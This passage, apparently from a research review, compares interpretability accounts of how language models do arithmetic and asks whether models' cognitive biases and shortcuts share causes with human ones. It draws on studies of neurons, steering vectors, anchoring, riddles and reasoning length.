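| Last digit of the sum | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Mainly the circle with period 10 | Features such as "ends in 5" |
| Size of the sum | Neurons for ranges | The line and the circle with period 100 | Features such as "near 92" |
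| How the numbers combine | Many neurons add to the logits of the answers they favour | Trigonometric identities, as a hypothesis | Features that work as lookup tables |

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the differences between the two studies, because Nikankin and colleagues also ran their main experiments on GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the test conditions differed. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and bare prompts such as "226 + 68 =", and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, which helped the model considerably.

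A single neuron can fit both of their accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to a neuron in GPT-J with this formula:

N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [cₜ × t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of cₜ,ₜ' × cos(2π(t − d) / T)]

Here each cosine has its own weight, written cₜ,ₜ', and its own shift, d, which sets where the cosine peaks. Suppose that a neuron has only one large weight, for the first number and the period 5, with a shift of 2. Its input depends on the remainder when the first number is divided by 5:

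| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the neuron | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Nikankin and colleagues would look at the 20% of prompts on which this neuron is most active. In all of them the remainder is 2, so they would classify the neuron as a heuristic for that remainder. (Llama3-8B has a real neuron with this label for both numbers in an addition.) Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the circle with period 5. Removing the neuron can't show who is right, because on either account the model should do worse without it.

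An earlier study had found similar periodic features in language models. Nikankin and colleagues had already called it "only a partial view", because many other kinds of features, and heuristics that rely on them, also help produce the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly concede that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model.

Some neurons would be hard to explain with the helix alone. In multiplication, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to multiples of 13, and no combination of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats every 13 numbers. A range neuron that is active only between 150 and 180 must also depend on something other than the circle with period 100, such as the line, because a neuron that depended only on that circle and peaked at 165 would peak at 65 as well. Counting such neurons when the model does addition would show how much of the mechanism the helix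 leaves out.

The main disagreement, though, is about how a model gets from the helices for two numbers to the helix for their sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. The model could use a table like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since there are only 100 pairs of last digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. It would then represent numbers as helices and add them with a bag of heuristics, so the two accounts would be compatible.

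### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B gets 75% of a set of multiplications right when they are written in symbols, 97% when they are in Python code and 65% when they are word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) investigates whether a model like this uses different neurons for each format, or the same neurons less successfully in some formats. The study used activation patching to rank the neurons in the later layers of three Llama models, separately for each format.

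The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when the researchers included more neurons. So all three formats seem to share a core of arithmetic neurons, while other neurons are more specific to one format. When the researchers left the shared neurons alone and set all the other neurons in the later layers to their average activity, the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only with those parts in place.

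Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, whether the activity came from code or a word problem. It corrected 80–85% of those in multiplication. In division, activity from word problems corrected about 90%, but activity from code was less reliable and corrected fewer mistakes as the number of neurons grew.

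Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing, so the repair depends on which neurons the researchers copy. But random neurons probably carry little information about the answer, while the shared neurons may carry the answer itself. In Llama-3-8B's additions written in symbols, labels about the result outnumber all other labels on the shared neurons by nearly four to one. The successful and failed runs use the same numbers and so have the same right answer, which the patch might simply copy from the successful run into the failed one.

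A control with mismatched numbers would help show what the neurons carry. Suppose researchers copy the activity from 20 + 33 in code into a failed run of 36 + 59 in symbols. The model should output 53 if the neurons carry a particular answer, but 95 if they carry something more general, such as a signal to add the numbers in the prompt. Naganna and colleagues include such a control in their design, but their written results compare only matching activity and random neurons. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment on ABA patterns by predicting a change to an answer that was wrong for both prompts.

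The repair shows that the later layers can use the activity whichever format it came from, which is a real kind of abstraction. But it doesn't show that the model has a general procedure for adding. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could work equally well in symbols, words and code and still be only one of many separate rules.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. That may be true of the later layers, but the mistake could occur earlier. For instance, if the model processed a word problem incorrectly, copying the later activity would still repair the answer. The paper cites research on a set of attention heads that carries the numbers to the last token in plain sums but fails to do so in word problems and code, so the formats may well differ in how the model collects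 the numbers.

### Labels, thresholds and damage

The evidence for heuristic neurons depends partly on labels that people chose. Nikankin and colleagues tested ranges of only a few fixed widths, for example, so a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". They acknowledge that a model's categories might differ from the ones people notice.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers studying networks that play Othello get very different results if they look for black and white squares than if they look for squares that belong to the player whose turn it is. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should combine internal evidence with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

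Reaching the 60% overlap required for a label is also stronger evidence for some rules than for others. The rule "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that responded at random would reach about 50%, and 60% is weak evidence for the label. The rule "the result is between 150 and 180" covers only 9% of the subtractions, so a random neuron would reach about 9%, and 60% is strong evidence. Nikankin and colleagues had no list of correct labels to check against, and they set the threshold by estimating the number of wrong classifications by hand.

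This may be one reason why Naganna and colleagues got mixed results when they labelled the shared neurons separately in each format. On average, only 31% of the neurons got exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, though chance would give 5% at most, and most of the others had some labels in common. But a neuron that scores 0.62 in symbols and 0.58 in code will lose a label even though its activity has hardly changed.

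Ablation has a different weakness. It can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the later layers might then fail because the state is strange, not because they lack the removed information. Replacing a neuron's activity with its average instead of zero only partly solves this. For example, if a model represents numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any number.

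Adding activity can cause the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues changed a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this took six times the normal activity. They also needed high strengths in experiments on how the model declines to answer, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Several procedures for one task

Even a perfect set of interventions might not identify a single procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Their example is the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and built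 100 networks for each. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96% of the time.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two networks share a procedure without first working out what it is. They alter parts of network A that don't affect its answers, which gives a variant with the same procedure. Then they check whether A's internal states are more like the variant's than like those of network B, and they repeat the comparison starting from B. After n rounds, with s comparisons in favour of the variant, the score is

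1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B share a procedure, the variant has an even chance of winning each comparison. Each round has two comparisons, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If the variant always wins, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Networks that sorted in different ways had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that counted. Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete such sentences. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

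Researchers could apply this test to addition by building one network known to use the Clock and another known to use a bag of heuristics, then comparing each with GPT-J. The comparison might not show which method GPT-J uses, because both networks could represent numbers on a helix and differ only in how they combine them. The test also requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't affect its answers, which is hard to determine for new inputs.

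### Predicting which rule a model will use

A stricter test of any description is whether it predicts what a model will do with inputs that weren't used to develop the description. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose internal activity could represent either a person's gender or their profession as a stand-in for gender. Both readings are reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on new data can decide between them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note similar calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable.

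Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small networks that had to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. One possible rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, so that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. The training strings satisfied either both rules or neither, and all the networks classified such strings almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that satisfied only the first rule.

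| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening parenthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
|) | no | no | yes |
| ))(( | yes | no | no |
|)( | yes | no | yes |

Most networks followed one of the two rules, but a few single-layer networks used a heuristic that accepted any string starting with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. A model can therefore keep a shortcut that has no visible effect until the inputs change.

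The researchers could partly predict which rule a network would follow from its attention heads. In some networks, certain heads distinguished the positions in a string where more parentheses had closed than opened. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. These heads still helped predict the rule when the researchers accounted for the networks' size and training settings.

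Most of these heads did not carry out the nesting rule, although they were a reliable sign that a network followed it. The researchers made the heads attend equally to all earlier positions and measured how well each network still followed the rule. Networks with heads that always looked for violations did worse, as expected. Networks with the more common kind, which looked for violations only if the string also ended in one, did better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule.

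This result also casts some doubt on ablation as a test of mechanisms. Removing the preferences lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings. If language models are similar, an ablation experiment on ordinary sums may not show which neurons matter for unusual sums.

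These networks were tiny and had a short list of possible rules, and the predictions relied on comparing many networks. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model to find out which internal signs go with which rule.

### Predicting mistakes

Researchers can make predictions about a single model if they already know how it solves a task. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change to the prompt. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. It checks the price against each limit and then combines the results.

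To estimate whether a model's answer to a new prompt is right, Huang and colleagues copy the part of the model's state that should hold an intermediate result into its runs on other prompts, which it has already answered correctly. If the model is using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, the answers to the other prompts should change as expected from that mechanism. The more often they do, the more likely the new answer is to be right. Huang and colleagues compare this method with two simpler ones, which use either the model's confidence in its answer or a classifier that checks the model's state for signs of mistakes without using information about the mechanism.

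The table shows the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For methods with several versions, it shows the best result.

| Task and change to the prompt | Confidence | Classifier | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, with a different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
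| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, with a longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Predictions based on the mechanism were the best in eight of ten such tests. Their advantage was largest where researchers understood the mechanism well, as in the first two rows, and small or absent where they knew only part of it. This is good evidence that these descriptions of the mechanism capture something the model uses. The result differs from the one with parentheses because Huang and colleagues started from parts of the model's state that were known to affect the answer, while the activity of many of Li and colleagues' heads only correlated with a rule.

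None of the three descriptions of addition has passed a test this strict. In Llama3-8B, the heuristic neurons supported the right answer about as strongly when the model got the sum wrong as when it got it right. GPT-J is often wrong by exactly 10, but this doesn't favour any one description, because the two-pathway account can also explain these errors as cases where the last digit is right but the estimate is off by more than 5.

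The descriptions would have to predict which sums the model gets wrong. For the two pathways, researchers could read the estimate from the model's state on new sums and predict that the answer will be off by 10 whenever the estimate is closer to that wrong number than to the right one. For the bag of heuristics, they could add up the neurons' contributions to each possible answer and predict that the model will choose the answer with the highest total. If one method predicted the mistakes much better than the other, that would be stronger evidence for its description than any label on a neuron.

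*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test with much harder mathematics, in a competition with 180 olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must judge, partly from the model's internal activity, whether it would still succeed if the problem changed, for instance if a triangle had sides of different lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials with a model of 8 billion parameters, a classifier that used the model's state at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time. A method that used the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time, but it did not identify any mechanism.

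## Whether shortcuts in people and models have the same causes

Language models sometimes make the same mistakes as people on the same questions. Psychologists infer people's mental shortcuts from their mistakes, and many researchers have done the same with models. But a model could make a human mistake because it computes the answer as a person does, because it was trained on a lot of text by people who make that mistake, or because later training encouraged it.

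### Ten cents

In the bat-and-ball problem, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, then

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

so x is 0.05. People who answer ten cents have probably subtracted $1 from $1.10. They could catch the mistake by checking it, since a ten-cent ball would mean a bat for $1.10 and a total of $1.20.

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave all three to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and it gave the tempting answer every time. They then changed the problem to say that the bat costs $1 more than the bat, which makes no sense. GPT-3 still answered ten cents, evidently without using the stated relation between the prices. It could have either subtracted the $1 from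 the total or recalled the famous problem.

Binz and Schulz gave 12 classic problems to GPT-3 and classed all 12 answers as human-like. They counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake, which makes the result less impressive. GPT-3 solved one of the problems, a card puzzle that most people get wrong, but it failed when the cards came in a different order.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 150 new problems of the same kinds. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

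| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 people | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, with an instruction to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-3 gave the tempting answer more often than people did. The numbers were new, so it must have got those answers from the numbers in the problem rather than copying them from the famous version. Smaller versions of GPT-3 had a stranger shortcut, repeating the number that appeared most often in the problem. One problem asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Here, repeating the most common number, 7, gives the correct answer.

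The ChatGPT models usually wrote out some reasoning before they answered, but that doesn't explain all of their improvement. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer. Even davinci-003 went from 0% to about 78% on problems like the bat and ball once the prompt included 30 solved examples. All of these problems can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. A model could learn that formula without ever having the wrong intuition, so a right answer doesn't show that it resisted one.

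### Reflection tests and riddles in 2026

Current models can answer reflection questions correctly even when playing people who are supposed to get them wrong. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) had models play hundreds of different people, some reflective and some not, and answer eight such questions. One asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole has no dirt in it, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right in every role. Fewer than 10% of the real people in the study got full marks on either of its two tests.

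Three other models did give tempting answers. On the better-known of the two tests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave them at almost exactly the human rate, though its characters tended to get either everything right or almost nothing. These models' error rates depended partly on how reflective their character was meant to be, so some of the errors were probably part of the act. A model that answers "27 cubic feet" because it is playing a careless person makes the same error as a careless person, but for a different reason.

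Multiple-choice questions are easier for models because they can check each option instead of finding the answer. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system called Jev chose correctly 99% of the time.

Familiar problems can still mislead models, but the cause seems to be different. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles, for instance by having the cowboy leave on Monday. They gave both versions to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

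| Who answered | Genuine riddles, correct | Altered riddles, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People often took a riddle too literally, while models found tricks where there were none. To test whether memory was responsible for the models' errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

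This is good evidence that the models' mistakes came partly from remembered text. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the results don't rule out the same problem in people. Somebody who has told the cowboy joke for years might well say "the horse is called Friday" before noticing the change. The models also answered with their reasoning modes off, so they may do better in normal use.

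Larger surveys find many more answers that look biased. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found bias-consistent answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. But some of these answers are defensible. One example question describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist. The study counts choosing the person in dress trousers as bias because it treats both people as equally likely to be the therapist. That is true before you know what they are wearing, but electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the person in dress trousers is more likely to be the therapist.

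### A direction for bias?

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether cognitive biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correspond to directions in the models' internal states. These directions are vectors that researchers can add or subtract to make a bias stronger or weaker.

The researchers first trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's state on prompts that could trigger a bias from its state on prompts that also told it to think carefully. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but they realised it was only detecting the extra instruction, so they designed new pairs of prompts to avoid this.

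In the new pairs, both prompts mention a heuristic. For judgement problems, one says that past examples are often a reliable guide and that such heuristics usually give reasonable answers, while the other says that past examples are unreliable and that heuristics can lead to errors. The classifier still told the two apart 97.8% of the time on average. But the words "reliable" and "unreliable" will put a model in different states whether or not it follows the advice, so the classifier may have found a direction for the advice rather than the bias.

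Changing the state is a better test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the difference between the two kinds of state to get a vector v, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered:

new state = old state − α × v

With the best choice of layer and strength α, the learned vectors lowered the bias score by 26–32%. But random vectors also reduced bias, and the learned vectors beat the controls by only 1.6%. A vector for one family of biases also worked about as well on the other families, lowering the score by 0.13 compared with 0.14 on its own family.

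Most of the reduction therefore doesn't seem to depend on what the vector represents. Strong steering in any direction may make the model's choices less regular. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%, so steering that made their choices more random would count as reducing this bias. Qwen's results fit that explanation, because its scores on other benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points when the researchers steered it away from judgement biases. Llama's fell by less than one point, so general damage to the model can't be the whole explanation.

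Steering had similar effects in Llama and Qwen, although their vectors were almost perpendicular. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two models organise biases in a similar way. The angle between the vectors is little evidence for or against this, because separately trained networks don't share a set of axes. Their vectors would probably be perpendicular even if both networks represented a bias identically.

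### Anchors

Anchoring is a good bias for comparing causes because it has a plausible mechanism in people, namely that they start from the anchor and adjust too little. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small models, with up to seven billion parameters, on questions modelled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Each prompt contains a question about whether a percentage, such as the share of Asian countries in the UN, is higher or lower than an anchor of 10 or 65, followed by a request for an estimate.

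The study didn't look inside the models, but it did record the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. The average answer, weighted by probability, is

expected answer = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

The higher anchor usually raised this number. The median difference was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though they answered a different question.

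A model could produce such a shift without adjusting from the anchor. Suppose it repeats the anchor 13% of the time and ignores it otherwise. Because the anchors are 55 points apart, its expected answer would be 0.13 × 55, or about 7.15 points, higher with the high anchor than with the low one, which is almost exactly the shift Valencia-Clavijo found. A model that started from the anchor and adjusted could show the same average shift. However, copying would leave a spike in probability at the anchor, while adjustment would move the whole range of plausible answers. The recorded probabilities should be enough to distinguish the two.

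Valencia-Clavijo measured how much the anchor contributes to the answers compared with the rest of the prompt. He divided each prompt into four parts, ran the model with every combination of parts, and averaged the change that the anchor made to the log-probability of each answer. The results often did not match how the anchor shifted the model's expected answer. In GPT-Neo, the higher anchor generally raised the estimates but often contributed less by this measure than the lower anchor.

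They could disagree because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. An anchor should make some answers more likely and others less likely, but if it makes "60%" more likely and "20%" less likely to the same degree, the two changes cancel out and its overall contribution is zero.

### Biased text, shortcuts and fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the fine-tuning data of two models to find out which stage matters more for biases. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on both Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds.

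They then measured 32 biases in each model. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1. The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores measures how much their biases differ.

| How the researchers grouped the models | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
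|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Pretraining matters more than the choice of fine-tuning data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same pretraining still differed a lot.

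Fine-tuning also seems to bring biases out. On a test of whether beliefs distort judgements of invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after fine-tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency which fine-tuning reveals. Another possibility is that a model has to understand a question before it can give a biased answer. Similarly, the smallest versions of GPT-3 gave odd answers to reflection questions, and only the larger versions gave the tempting answers.

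We can't tell from the experiment what about pretraining causes the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in both training text and architecture, so the cause could be biased text or the way each network computes.

Imitation is the obvious explanation for shared shortcuts, because people write most of the text that models learn from. If models readily copy biased reasoning, we might expect them to pick it up from a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this with eight models and nine biases. Before each decision, the model received either a user message showing one of the biases, a neutral message, or no message.

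None of the eight models showed signs of copying the user's particular bias. For example, a user who anchored did not make them anchor more than a user with a different bias did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias score fell by 0.020 when the user's bias matched the one being tested and by 0.026 when it didn't, a difference well within chance. Biased messages made five of the eight models significantly less biased than neutral messages did, perhaps because the models recognised the bias and avoided it.

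This is evidence against simple imitation within a conversation. It is much weaker evidence about imitation in training, where a model learns from billions of sentences and nobody labels the biased ones. Weerasekara and colleagues also found that even a neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models, so a bias score depends heavily on the form of the prompt.

Networks can develop shortcuts without imitating people. The small network that learned to rely on a single cue when storage was limited was trained only on right answers, not on human choices. GPT-3 doesn't seem to have learned its habit of repeating the most common number from people either. The memorised riddles, however, suggest that text is the cause. Even when a model and a person both learn from examples, they can learn differently, as GPT-J did when it counted every occurrence of a word rather than every distinct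 word.

Researchers would have to control the pretraining text to separate these causes for a particular bias. They could train one small model on descriptions of judgements that follow probability theory and another on descriptions of typical human judgements. A bias that appeared in both models would have to come from the network or the task. If it appeared only in the second, imitation would be the better explanation. They could then give both models the same fine-tuning to see whether that also contributes to the bias.

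### Mental arithmetic

Mental arithmetic allows a closer comparison, because psychologists have studied it for decades and researchers have examined how models do it internally. Adults remember the answers to many small sums. They work out others with a procedure, such as turning 8 + 7 into 8 + 2 + 5. They generally take longer and make more mistakes with larger numbers, partly because they have practised large sums less and partly because those sums need more steps.

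People also use partial information to check answers. They reject 8 + 4 = 23 faster than 8 + 4 = 14, since 23 is obviously too big. They can reject 8 + 4 = 13 without adding, because two even numbers never have an odd sum.

| Sign of the method in people | Nearest counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Remembered answers to small sums | Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9 |
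| A rough sense of the answer's size | Neurons for ranges of results, and features such as "near 92" |
| Checking whether the answer should be odd or even | Neurons that respond to even numbers or raise the logits of even answers |
| More mistakes with larger numbers | Lower accuracy on sums with more digits |
| More time for larger numbers | None within a forward pass, but written reasoning can get longer |

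Shortcuts in people and models are most alike when they rely on memory. In both cases a stored fact replaces a calculation, and practice or training strengthens it. But a person who remembers 6 + 9 recalls the whole answer, 15, while the model's pathway for last digits supplies only the 5 and another pathway determines the size of the answer.

People and Llama3-8B may use the difference between odd and even numbers for different purposes. A person can use it to reject a proposed answer, while in Llama3-8B it helps to produce the answer, along with many other partial rules.

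GPT-J's most common addition error looks like a schoolchild's mistake but probably has a different cause. Someone who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry gets 85, which is 10 too low. GPT-J's wrong answers were also most often 10 too low, but these errors weren't significantly more common in sums that needed a carry. The better explanation is that the model misread a repeating pattern in its own representation of the answer.

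There is less evidence on whether problem size affects models for the same reasons it affects people. A useful test would compare sums of similar difficulty that appear at different rates in the training text. Models should do better on the common sums if the effect comes from remembered answers, but if it comes from the number of steps, whether a sum requires carrying should matter more than how common it is.

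People are also faster to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are far apart, and slower when the larger one appears in smaller type. They respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found text-based versions of all three effects in GPT-3, but no anchoring. Because GPT-3 has no hands, its left-right effect can't have quite the same cause as the human one. It may have learned from text that small numbers go with "left" and large ones with "right", as on a ruler.

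The effect of distance is more likely to have a shared cause. People seem to represent quantities imprecisely, so they confuse 8 and 9 more easily than 2 and 9. The models that compared lengths also did worst when the lengths were close, but coarse cues predicted their answers much better than closeness did.

### Does written reasoning override shortcuts?

In dual-process theory, deliberation can override an intuitive answer. Written reasoning looks like a natural counterpart in a model. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were intuitive but wrong fell from 80% to 29%. This is a kind of override, but most of the answers GPT-3 gave instead were wrong in other ways.

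Newer models let users choose how much they reason, so researchers can vary it directly. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, did this with six models that operated a web browser. In 3,600 grocery shopping trips, the models chose between two products in each of six categories. In some trips the shop had preselected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. These are nudges, small changes to how options appear that steer choices without restricting them.

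The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so without an effect the models should have chosen it half the time.

| Nudge | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product. The share of choices that kept that product fell from 92% to 86%, which roughly halves the odds of keeping it, from about 11.5 to 1 to about 6 to 1. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share fell from 84% to 48%, so the nudge stopped working. Reasoning made the label more effective, most clearly in GPT-5.4-mini, where the share choosing the labeled product rose from 91% to 99%.

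Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence rather than removing it. They relate this to dual-process theory, in which a preselected option works automatically while information about other people's choices works through reflection. But high customer satisfaction is also some evidence that a product is good, and much stronger evidence than preselection. A model with no tastes has little else to go on. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that models with more time to reason rely less on a poor cue and more on a good one. Take-the-best also chooses by one good cue, so the models may still have been using a shortcut, but a better one.

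People in the original shopping experiment were less easily nudged than the models. How much they enjoyed effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference to how easily they were nudged, although enjoying such thinking is not the same as being made to do more of it.

Another way to compare written reasoning with deliberation is to see when it gets longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested an open reasoning model on sentences that people find hard to process. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", for instance, readers usually take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". The model wrote slightly more about such sentences than about similar ones that don't mislead readers. It wrote over 1,000 tokens more about sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine but make no sense. Its reasoning also tended to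 be longer where people understood less.

So the amount of reasoning varies with difficulty, much as human effort does, but the content of the reasoning was less human-like. People normally stop thinking about a simple sentence once they understand it, whereas the model sometimes kept going long after it had found the answer, or got stuck repeating itself, even on easy sentences.

Several researchers who use the terms System 1 and System 2 for models warn against taking them literally. Halimeh and colleagues say the parallel concerns behaviour, not the underlying computation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, call the two systems a metaphor when applied to models, and cite critics who think they are only a metaphor for people too. If those critics are right, people don't have two separate mechanisms, so finding the two systems in a model wouldn't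 show that it shares a mechanism with people.

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built networks of words from free associations, which stand for System 1, and from definitions and categories, which stand for System 2. In the human data, gender stereotypes were consistently weaker in the System 2 networks. Networks built from the answers of Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B showed no consistent difference. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models regulate bias differently. However, the human associations came from thousands of ordinary people, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a database compiled by experts. Lexicographers may write less stereotyped definitions than most people would, so the difference between the two human networks could partly reflect who supplied the data.

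To test directly whether written reasoning overrides a shortcut, researchers could stop a model before it reasons, record which answer it favours, and compare that with its final answer. They should do this both for problems where the tempting answer is wrong and for versions where it is right. If written reasoning works like deliberation, the model should often start with the tempting answer in both versions and abandon it only where it is wrong. If the model favours the right answer from the start, there was no shortcut to override, and the model only wrote out what it had already worked out.
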